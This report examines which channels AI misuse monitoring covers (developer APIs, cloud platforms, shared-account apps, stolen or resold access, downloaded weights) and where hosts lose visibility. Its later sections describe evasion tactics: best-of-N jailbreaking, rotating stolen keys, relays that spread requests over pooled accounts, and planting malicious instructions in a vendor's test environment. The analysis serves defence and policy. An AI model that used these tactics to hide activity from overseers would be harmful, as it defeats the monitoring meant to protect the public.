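# Which Channels AI Misuse Monitoring Should Cover Beyond API Access and Model Weights

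## What do API monitoring and weight controls already cover?

AI misuse monitoring means looking for people who use AI models to do harm, usually to cut off their access. Misuse is deliberate use by a person or group for purposes such as network intrusion, fraud or weapons work. Accidents and models that misbehave unprompted raise different problems. AI companies counter misuse mainly by monitoring requests to the services they run and restricting who can obtain a copy of the model. Both controls work best when the company that trained a model also runs it and deals with its users directly. But people also reach frontier models, the most capable of their time, through cloud platforms, other companies' apps and accounts that belong to somebody else, and they can download some models.

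A model's developer is the company that trained it. Its host is whoever runs it on their computers and answers requests. The two can differ, as when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a hosted model, usually with a secret key that identifies the account to the host. A channel is a way of getting a model to do work. Channels differ in who runs the model and which intermediaries connect it to the user.

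The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and if the developer publishes them for download, it becomes an open-weight model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which can add skills or remove safeguards. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the model and the external environment. The model itself only returns text, some of which the scaffold turns into commands that a computer executes.

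### Abuse monitoring on a developer's own service

Abuse monitoring is a host's automated and human review of requests and outputs for signs of misuse. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have described how they do it. These are the companies' own accounts, but they broadly agree.

API monitoring starts at sign-up. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent account creation but gives no details. For a few uses, Anthropic now also asks customers to verify their identity. *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie for individuals, plus a legal name, address and registration number for those who sign up on behalf of an organisation. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. For most accounts, Anthropic presumably has less evidence of identity,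 such as the details the customer typed in and a means of payment.

Classifiers then screen requests as they arrive. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or fine-tuned to recognise one kind of violation, and several can run at once alongside the main conversation. If one flags an attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer elsewhere. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with a database of known illegal ones), along with user reports.

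Hosts keep logs because screening one request at a time misses a lot of misuse. If one account requests nine thousand polite comments for a local newspaper's website, each in a different invented voice, it is running an influence operation, but each request looks innocent on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread tasks over many sessions and accounts, so a host cannot detect it by checking each exchange and then discarding the data. OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier outputs from its API for up to 30 days by default, though some customers have terms that exclude their content. One technique for reading logs in bulk is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and a second pass analyses the summaries together for account-level patterns.

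Human investigators at Anthropic take over from there. They compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage. They also check Anthropic's records against outside threat data and follow hacker forums and messaging platforms. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the cycle: detect the activity, investigate what the user did and how, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards, and share the findings with governments and other companies when relevant.

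Bans are by far the most common visible result of monitoring. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of its decisions. Published investigations are much rarer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts a little over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical. Such reports therefore show the most striking cases of misuse. A more representative picture requires a larger set of banned accounts.

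### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The set is a subset of the accounts that the company investigated and banned in that year, and includes only those whose malicious activity the researchers knew well enough to classify.

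For each account, they summarised the observed activity, extracted the methods from the summary, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (the goal of a step, such as avoiding detection) and techniques (how the attacker pursues it). This yielded 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used the model for 16 techniques.

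They also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. ARiES adds its components instead, so someone who has built working malware with the model but has no known victim still scores above zero. This suits a company that wants to catch such people early. The drawback is that the score ranks how worrying a case looks to Anthropic and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

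Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 84.4% used it for some form of defence evasion. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. These accounts averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk users better than any other technique. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

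Two of the negative results matter more for the choice of channels. First, a user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Second, about 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people who used only the chat window, only the API or only the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. The most dangerous case, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It differed in its scaffolding, software the group had built that let the model chain the stages of an intrusion together and carry out most of them without a person.

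The scores draw on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's API, all of which Anthropic runs. The study does not compare these users with people who reached a model through a reseller or ran one on their own computers, so the interface result is not evidence that channels do not matter.

The 832 accounts also can't show how much misuse there is. The sample includes only people who used Claude, were caught, were banned under the cyber rules, and left enough traces to classify. The total depends on the share who get caught, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the 832 were everyone Anthropic caught. The total would be 1,664 malicious cyber accounts if it catches half of them and 83,200 if it catches one in a hundred. Even a perfect estimate would cover only one company's models. The 11.4 million bans can't serve as a denominator, because they include breaches of every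 policy, including the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, and because the periods only partly overlap. Guru and colleagues also treat accounts and actors as interchangeable, though one person can hold several accounts and a group can share one.

The rise from 33% to 56% needs similar care, because it is a change in the mix of caught accounts, and a share can rise while the total falls. The study acknowledges that better detection may have contributed, but it also reports more requests for work inside live networks, which is consistent with a real shift. Future editions will be even harder to compare, because Anthropic has used the findings to expand its classifiers towards the techniques associated with high scores, and will therefore catch more accounts that use them. The study still shows that people misused Claude for every stage of a cyberattack, and that Anthropic, as the host,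 could see this misuse in some detail.

Even a host that sees a lot may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some groups use different AI models at different points in their work. A company can't tell from its own records whether a group did a task with a rival's model or didn't do it at all.

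### Control over weights

The second control protects the model's weights, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued are the thing to guard. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the weights are the result. Someone who steals them can skip the training and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power to answer requests, which is much less than training takes. After that, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

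RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five levels of capability, and defined five levels of security to match threats that include high-priority operations by nation-states. They thought weights were easier to defend than other secrets. A frontier model's files run to terabytes, so someone copying them out is easier to notice than an engineer leaving with a memorized architecture, and most staff can work through interfaces that never expose the full file. Even so, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irretrievably when they wrote.

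RAND explicitly left misuse of legitimate APIs out of scope as a separate problem, but the two controls depend on each other. Weight security helps keep abuse monitoring meaningful. While the weights stay on the host's machines, every request passes through the host's logs, but the developer can't log requests to a stolen copy.

All of this assumes that the developer wants to keep the weights private. Once the weights are published, RAND notes, there is no value in securing particular copies, and the control becomes the decision to publish. Developers cannot reverse that decision, because nobody can recall a release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), closed developers combine safety training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. Only the safety training remains in a downloaded model, and users can fine-tune it away.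 Licence terms do little to replace the missing safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military uses of its open-weight models, which were allegedly used for military purposes anyway.

Developers have options between releasing a model's weights to everyone and withholding them entirely. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that for models above a danger threshold, developers could allow downloads only to credentialed researchers, or let people experiment in an environment that never gives them the raw weights. Developers would then have a list of who has access, at least until someone on it passes the file on. These schemes also apply only to developers who adopt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so one company's decision to withhold its weights delays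 open access to similar capabilities only for a limited time if others publish theirs.

### Who sees what in each channel

Abuse monitoring tracks accounts, and an account identifies a customer. When that customer is a business with its own users, the host's records show the business. Anthropic advises companies that build on its API to store an ID with each call and to consider assigning IDs to their users, so the app maker holds any link between a request and a person. On Azure, Microsoft does the reviewing. It usually gives a customer the chance to explain or fix abusive behaviour, and can suspend access if the customer does not. If someone uses stolen credentials, the account is real but the name attached to it is wrong. Weight controls are strict until the weights are released or stolen, but have no effect afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that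 once people have downloaded a model, the developer has no central point from which to observe what they do with it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after a model's release into data on how companies integrate and use the model, data on how people use the applications built on it, and data on impacts and incidents. Different parties tend to hold these three kinds. For spotting misuse, it is more practical to ask who can see the user's identity, who can see the requests, and who can see the actions that follow.

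A bakery owner might ask a model to check every link on her website and list the broken ones. Answering this harmless request involves an action in the world, because software has to visit each page.

| Channel | Route of the bakery request | Who can see the user's identity | Who can see the requests | Who can see the resulting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | She types it into the developer's app | The developer, as far as sign-up details are true | The developer | The developer, if its own tools visit the pages |
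| Cloud platform | Her firm's software sends it to a model on a cloud company's servers | The cloud company knows the firm; the firm knows her | The firm and the cloud company; the developer only if the arrangement provides for it | The firm; the cloud company in part, if the software runs there |
| Third-party app | She asks the assistant in her website builder, which forwards it to a hosted model | The app maker; the host knows only the app maker | The app maker and the host | The app maker |
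| Stolen or resold access | It goes out under a dentist's account, directly or through a relay (an intermediary that forwards requests) | Perhaps the reseller; the host sees the dentist | The host, under the wrong name; the relay, if there is one | Whoever runs the software that visits the pages |
| Downloaded weights | A model on her own computer answers it | Nobody else | Nobody else | Nobody else on the model's side |
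| Third-party scaffolding | An agent program on her laptop splits the job into forty requests to a hosted model | The host knows the account holder; the program's author may know nobody | The host, in forty pieces | Her laptop has the full record; the host gets what the program sends back |

The developer can see the user's identity, the requests and the actions for itself only in the top row, and only if the page visits happen on its own machines. When an agent runs on the user's computer, the model requests a page, and the program fetches it and sends the contents back so that the model can continue. The host learns of the action from that report and usually has no independent view of the computer. It cannot tell from the text alone whether the site belongs to the bakery or to a stranger whose weak points the user is mapping.

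The rows also combine, with very different results. The espionage group in Anthropic's study used its own scaffolding but sent the work to Claude, so the requests still passed through a host that monitored them. If the group had used the same kind of scaffolding around downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate. Whoever runs the bakery's web server is not in the table but has a record in all six cases. The server's logs show a burst of visits, one per page, but ordinarily don't show which model requested the pages or whether a model was involved.

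## Who monitors a model sold through clouds, apps and partners?

Contracts determine which company keeps the logs when people use a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) through a cloud company or a third-party app. They also determine how long that company keeps the logs and whether its staff may read them. Several of these contracts changed during 2026, largely because of a dispute over zero data retention, a contract term under which the host does not store a customer's requests and outputs after answering.

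### Closed models on the three large clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through Bedrock, and its data retention terms vary by model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, neither AWS nor Anthropic stores what a customer sends to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can use Claude Fable, a more capable model, only after turning on a setting that lets AWS keep every prompt and output and have its staff review them. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

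AWS reviews Fable traffic on Bedrock because Anthropic requires it, but Anthropic does not receive the content. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since taken over the review, so customers no longer have to trust a second company with their data. But Anthropic's investigators, who find misuse partly by comparing accounts, can't compare Bedrock conversations with those on Anthropic's own platform.

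Google sells models through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud says that for most of these models, classifiers look for suspicious activity, and Google may then log the customer's prompts for its employees to assess. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt from this logging by default. For models it designates "Advanced AI", Google logs every prompt and response. These include OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, all versions of Claude Fable, and Claude Mythos. Mythos shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners.

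It is less clear what Anthropic receives from Google. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the logs where Google stores them, and Google mentions that developers deploy such tools.

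On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI no access to customers' prompts. Algorithms look for signs of abuse, AI systems review a sample of the suspicious traffic, and Microsoft employees examine it where necessary. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service and reviews the content that its safety systems flag, even when a model runs on Azure's computers. In Foundry, all Claude models are available on Anthropic's own infrastructure and some are also available on Azure's, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. A customer can therefore log in through Microsoft and pay Microsoft while Anthropic does the monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default minimum retention for Fable and Mythos is 30 days on every platform.

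| Model and cloud | What the host stores by default | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems; AWS staff if flagged |
| Most models on Google Cloud | Prompts from suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff |
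| "Advanced AI" models on Google Cloud | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated tools of Google and the developer; Google staff if flagged |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Prompts and outputs for human review | No published figure | Microsoft staff if flagged |
| Claude Fable on Azure | All traffic | 30 days, longer if flagged | Anthropic's automated systems; approved Anthropic reviewers if flagged |

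Google's stricter tier stores far more data than its ordinary tier but keeps it for a third as long. An earlier version of Google's terms also allowed suspicious prompts to be kept for only 30 days. Anthropic can keep flagged Fable content for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft's privacy page for Azure OpenAI used to give a retention period of 30 days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer, Simon (2025), noticed that the number was gone and asked on Microsoft's help forum whether the policy still applied. A Microsoft employee, Singh (2025), replied almost two years ago that it did.

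When a cloud company finds abuse, it acts against its customer. AWS emails the address on the account and can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not reply. Google also contacts the customer first. If one of the customer's own users is responsible, only the customer can remove that person without cutting off everyone else.

### Apps that share one account

An app maker typically sends all its users' requests to the host through a single account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the developer, the company that deploys the model and the end user as separate potential adversaries. It also explains why customer checks get harder once a model is in use. A company that rents computing power to train a model is usually large, identifiable and committed to a long job, while a host that answers API requests handles enormous numbers of small ones, many generated by software. On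 Azure, each request carries the ID of the customer's resource, which separates one company's traffic from another's but doesn't identify a person.

Suppose an app has 20,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, and one user spends 40 of their 50 planning a network intrusion. The host receives a million requests that day. If its classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests and catches half of the harmful ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 20 true ones. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 from day to day by chance, so the 20 true ones would not stand out in the total. A reviewer would have to read around 50 flagged requests to find a harmful one.

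The app maker could attach a stable ID to each user's requests, as Anthropic suggests its customers consider doing. An ordinary user's ID would then get one false flag every 20 days, while the intruder's would get 20 flags in a day. The host could read the intruder's requests together and block that ID without cutting off the other 19,999 people. The ID can be a random string, so the host needn't learn anyone's name.

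IDs help only if the app maker assigns them carefully and honestly. A careless app maker may let the same person open ten accounts, and a complicit one can issue a new ID with every request. An ID from one app also won't match the same person's ID in another. In Ansari's broader survey of 20 ways to govern models in use, 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but they too work only when the deploying company cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities.

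Contracts put much of the burden on the app maker. When OpenAI agrees to leave a customer's content out of its abuse logs, it makes that customer responsible for its users' compliance. OpenAI therefore relies most on self-policing by the customers whose activity it can see least. Anthropic limits its temporary offer of zero retention on Fable to customers' internal business applications, though the makers of certain products built on Claude may extend the option to their own eligible business customers. One of them is Cognition, which makes AI coding agents and welcomed Anthropic's newer safeguards on the ground that "customer data and identities never leave our side".

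### Fine-tuning on the host's computers

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers it wants, the host trains a private variant, and the customer sends requests to that variant as it would to any other model. The host can look for misuse in the training examples, the variant and the later requests.

OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs. It keeps abuse logs on these jobs for 30 days and stores their other data until the customer deletes it. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models on Azure for harmful responses but records only whether the model is fit to deploy. This protects the customer's privacy, but an investigator who later suspects the model will see only that it passed, and the customer may have deleted the training data by then.

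A test of this sort also covers only the harms its designers thought to include, so monitoring later requests matters more. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, while controls the platform runs around it can persist. Azure filters the prompts and outputs of fine-tuned models just as it does for the originals. Someone who trains away a hosted model's refusals still has to get harmful requests past those filters, which gives hosted models a large safety advantage over downloaded ones.

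### Evaluators, staff and vetted users

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release and sometimes with access to the model's internals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven categories of risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that outlasts the work. It rates these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

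Content classifiers are little help here, because evaluators are hired to ask for harmful things, such as malware. The developer has to judge a request by who sent it, whether the agreed test covers it and whether the contract is still running, which is why Hurel and colleagues' principles include least privilege (giving people only the access their task needs) and time limits. Their framework excludes government regulators and law enforcement, though governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. A government that uses a model for classified work may refuse all outside review, and then only its own security staff could notice misuse.

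When a developer's own employees use its models, the user, the host and the person reading the logs may all work for the same company. Anthropic's rules for reading customers' stored conversations show one way to separate these roles. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read the conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every access. But these rules protect customers from staff and do not govern what staff ask the models to do. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but that its obligations remain undeveloped for individual requests.

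Vetted customers sometimes accept closer monitoring in return for wider access. On Google Cloud, ordinary use of recent Opus and Sonnet models falls outside the "Advanced AI" tier, but once a customer turns on Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Google logs everything. This exchange is sensible because vetting establishes who a customer is when it applies, and logs can show what it does afterwards. Azure customers with access to Mythos must sign in with tokens that typically expire after an hour, so a leaked token soon stops working.

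Google treats one of its own models more leniently. It logs prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) for up to 30 days, but stores them inside the customer's environment. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review by default, but those on the standard online terms are not. Both groups use the same model, so the exemption depends on the contract and has no obvious connection to risk.

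### What zero retention protects and what it costs

Many companies have good reasons to refuse data retention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its rules, and those in regulated industries described material that only cleared people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. If these companies approve another company to store data, they may also have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Stored prompts can also be stolen or leaked. Concerns about data handling lead some buyers to forgo a service. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who says a client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Claude through Azure for this reason.

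Rules on where data may be stored can reduce monitoring as a side effect. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored outside the United States to get approval for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention. Both keep customers' prompts and responses out of OpenAI's abuse logs. Modified abuse monitoring still lets OpenAI store them for features such as conversation history, while zero data retention switches off much of that storage. A European company that only wanted its data kept in Europe is therefore also removed from ordinary content logging. OpenAI still keeps suspected child abuse images for manual review, whatever the contract.

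Under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot look back at earlier ones. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If a classifier misses the version that works, there is no record of the failed attempts to compare it with. Microsoft likewise warns customers that detection may be less accurate without human review. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in defending zero retention, acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates in its announcement how much misuse single-request checks miss, so the size of the loss is unknown.

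Restrictions on who gets these terms limit the damage. Microsoft accepts applications for modified monitoring only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter criteria for advanced models. A fraudster therefore can't get modified monitoring simply by opening an account and selecting it. But someone who steals an approved customer's credentials also gets that customer's privacy terms, and Anthropic cites such thefts as a reason for storing traffic.

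Keeping only flagged traffic, as AWS does for OpenAI's models, is the simplest compromise. It avoids storing most customers' data while preserving evidence for an investigation. It fails when each request looks harmless on its own, because nothing is stored and the pattern can't be found later.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed analysing requests together without letting their own staff read them. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, a little over two months after Anthropic began requiring data retention for Fable. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described it as a way to compete with Anthropic. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems search it for patterns and send OpenAI only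 the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer can choose to share the content to appeal.

Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers get plain zero retention on Fable. On Bedrock, this interim arrangement lasts until December 31, 2026.

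Both designs should work well for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. They are weaker when the customer is a front company or an app maker that profits from abusive users. Anthropic's scheme would send the alert to that customer. OpenAI would still receive an alert and could suspend the account, but it would have to rely on the customer for the evidence.

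## What happens to monitoring when access is stolen or resold?

When access is stolen or resold, the host still logs the activity but attributes it to the wrong person. If a criminal steals the API key from a dentist's booking software, the host still receives every prompt, runs its classifiers and stores whatever its contract with the dentist allows. But it compares the requests with the dentist's history and sends any warning to the dentist. If it suspends the account, the dentist's bookings stop and the criminal looks for another key. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen AI credential, use computing power at someone else's expense, and avoid being identified because the activity appears under the owner's name.

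How much visibility each observer loses depends on the kind of access. Besides API keys, thieves take session tokens, the data a website gives a browser after sign-in so the user doesn't have to re-enter a password. They also break into gateways, which companies run to route requests to models from several hosts.

| Kind of access | What the model's host sees | What the rightful owner can notice | Who could link the requests to one person |
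|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The thief's requests mixed with the owner's | Extra usage or a higher bill | The host, in part, from content and network addresses |
| Stolen browser session | A signed-in customer, perhaps at an unfamiliar address | A usage limit that runs out while the owner is away | The host, in part |
| Hijacked gateway | Requests from a company's usual system | Entries in the gateway's logs, if the intruder leaves them alone | The company |
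| Hijacked server running downloaded weights | The victim is the host | Heavy load on its own machines | The victim |
| Relay with pooled accounts | Many strangers' requests spread over many accounts | Nothing, if the relay opened the accounts itself | The relay |

### Stolen keys, sessions and servers

Customers leak keys in many ordinary ways. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets, but then Gemini changed the rules* reports that a scan of a November 2025 archive of public web pages found 2,863 working Google keys that could give strangers access to Gemini. Malware on people's computers also steals session tokens. According to Clubic's *Sur Telegram, des logs d'infostealers exposent des sessions d'IA*, the identity company Okta examined a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 of them still valid when the sample appeared.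 Anyone who replays a valid token gets into the account without a password or a second authentication step.

Three of Anthropic's cases from 2026 show what attackers do with such access. In the spring, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys, which the hacktivist rotated so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked.

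Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, stole AI keys from companies they had already broken into. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another case, a Russian-speaking group stole an AI vendor's keys for several model providers by planting malicious instructions in the vendor's automated test environment. The group switched its own attacks to those keys and targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed.

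These cases suggest that detection based on content still works when access is stolen, though like Anthropic's other published cases, they don't show how many users escape notice. A request to break into a retailer's network looks suspicious whoever owns the key. Evidence about the account is much less useful, because the sign-up details belong to a genuine customer.

The owner may not notice either. In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, after one of its researchers put an agent dashboard online with faulty sign-in protection (METR, 2026). The attacker asked the agent for its key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR often runs very large evaluations and was used to strange error messages, so the theft did not stand out. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to check, and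 it could not set a spending limit on that key.

Thieves who resell access tend to be more conspicuous. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises their November report, in which one thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly a million dollars. That is at least 17 calls a second, at about two dollars each. In several other incidents, attackers turned on cloud AI services that the victim had switched off. Such a company has no normal AI usage to compare with, but any usage should be a warning.

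An intruder who needs help with one attack may use far less than a reseller. A few hundred requests can be hard to distinguish from a busy company's normal daily variation, so a sudden rise in spending is better evidence of resale than of misuse. Resellers can also go unnoticed at first. One group checked stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

Gateways attract attackers because they hold keys for several hosts. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI server, in which attackers tried to steal credentials and make money from the victims' computing power. Mandiant saw an attacker exploit a flaw in LiteLLM to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. When an attacker sends requests through a hijacked gateway, they look to each host like traffic from a familiar customer. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and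 how to repel them* warns that attackers also look for servers where companies run models themselves. If these servers run downloaded weights, no outside host receives the requests, and the victim has the only logs.

### Relays and the resale market

A relay's customer buys a key, enters the relay's address in a coding tool and then works as usual. The relay sends each request through one of its accounts and returns the answer. One such service, Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of the official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). It took payment in cryptocurrency and, by its own description, pooled accounts that had received free credits, such as a $100 bonus for AWS's Bedrock. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users.

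Poison Claude offered Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, which does not retain requests to that model by default. The relay could therefore have a copy of a request when the companies that might want to investigate it had none.

Pooling also hides patterns that span several requests. Suppose a relay assigns each request at random to one of 500 accounts, and a customer sends 40 requests while planning an intrusion. On average, only one or two pairs of those requests would land in the same account. A host that reviews accounts one by one would see about 40 accounts, most with a single odd request among other people's work. An app maker that shares one account among its users can fix this by attaching user IDs, but a relay that sells forbidden access has a strong incentive not to.

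The relay's operator can read everything that passes through the relay, so the operator is best placed to notice misuse. But it earns money from the customers it would have to report, and it may earn more by selling their data. Okta warns that the operator could leak or sell customers' prompts, and Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought conversations with Claude that intermediaries had logged.

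Some relays depend on theft. Help Net Security reports that some criminals break into companies while others run the resale services. One service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers concluded that it could profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) quotes Jamie Collier of Google, who said that his team had seen only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of the year and now saw an ecosystem. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during 2026.

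Much of the demand comes from places where AI companies don't sell their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models. Resellers like these advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The American companies ban this use, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many buyers are simply developers looking for cheap access.

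State-linked hackers use the same kinds of tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one China-linked group, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another tried to use a script that registers premium accounts automatically. The share of relay traffic that involves misuse is unknown. A host that identifies a relay learns that the relay's customers are hiding their identity or location, or saving money, but not which customers are dangerous.

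### Which model answered?

Relays can also send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which use their own credentials to sell indirect access to closed models in restricted regions and don't disclose where requests go. They searched the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used model APIs, 21 of which relied on a shadow API. They then searched for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new services. In total, they found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17.

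In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked eight models on each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting method that sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with profiles of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one poorly. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly rejected 3% of honest services, so 24 checks should produce fewer than one false failure on average. Two services that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model.

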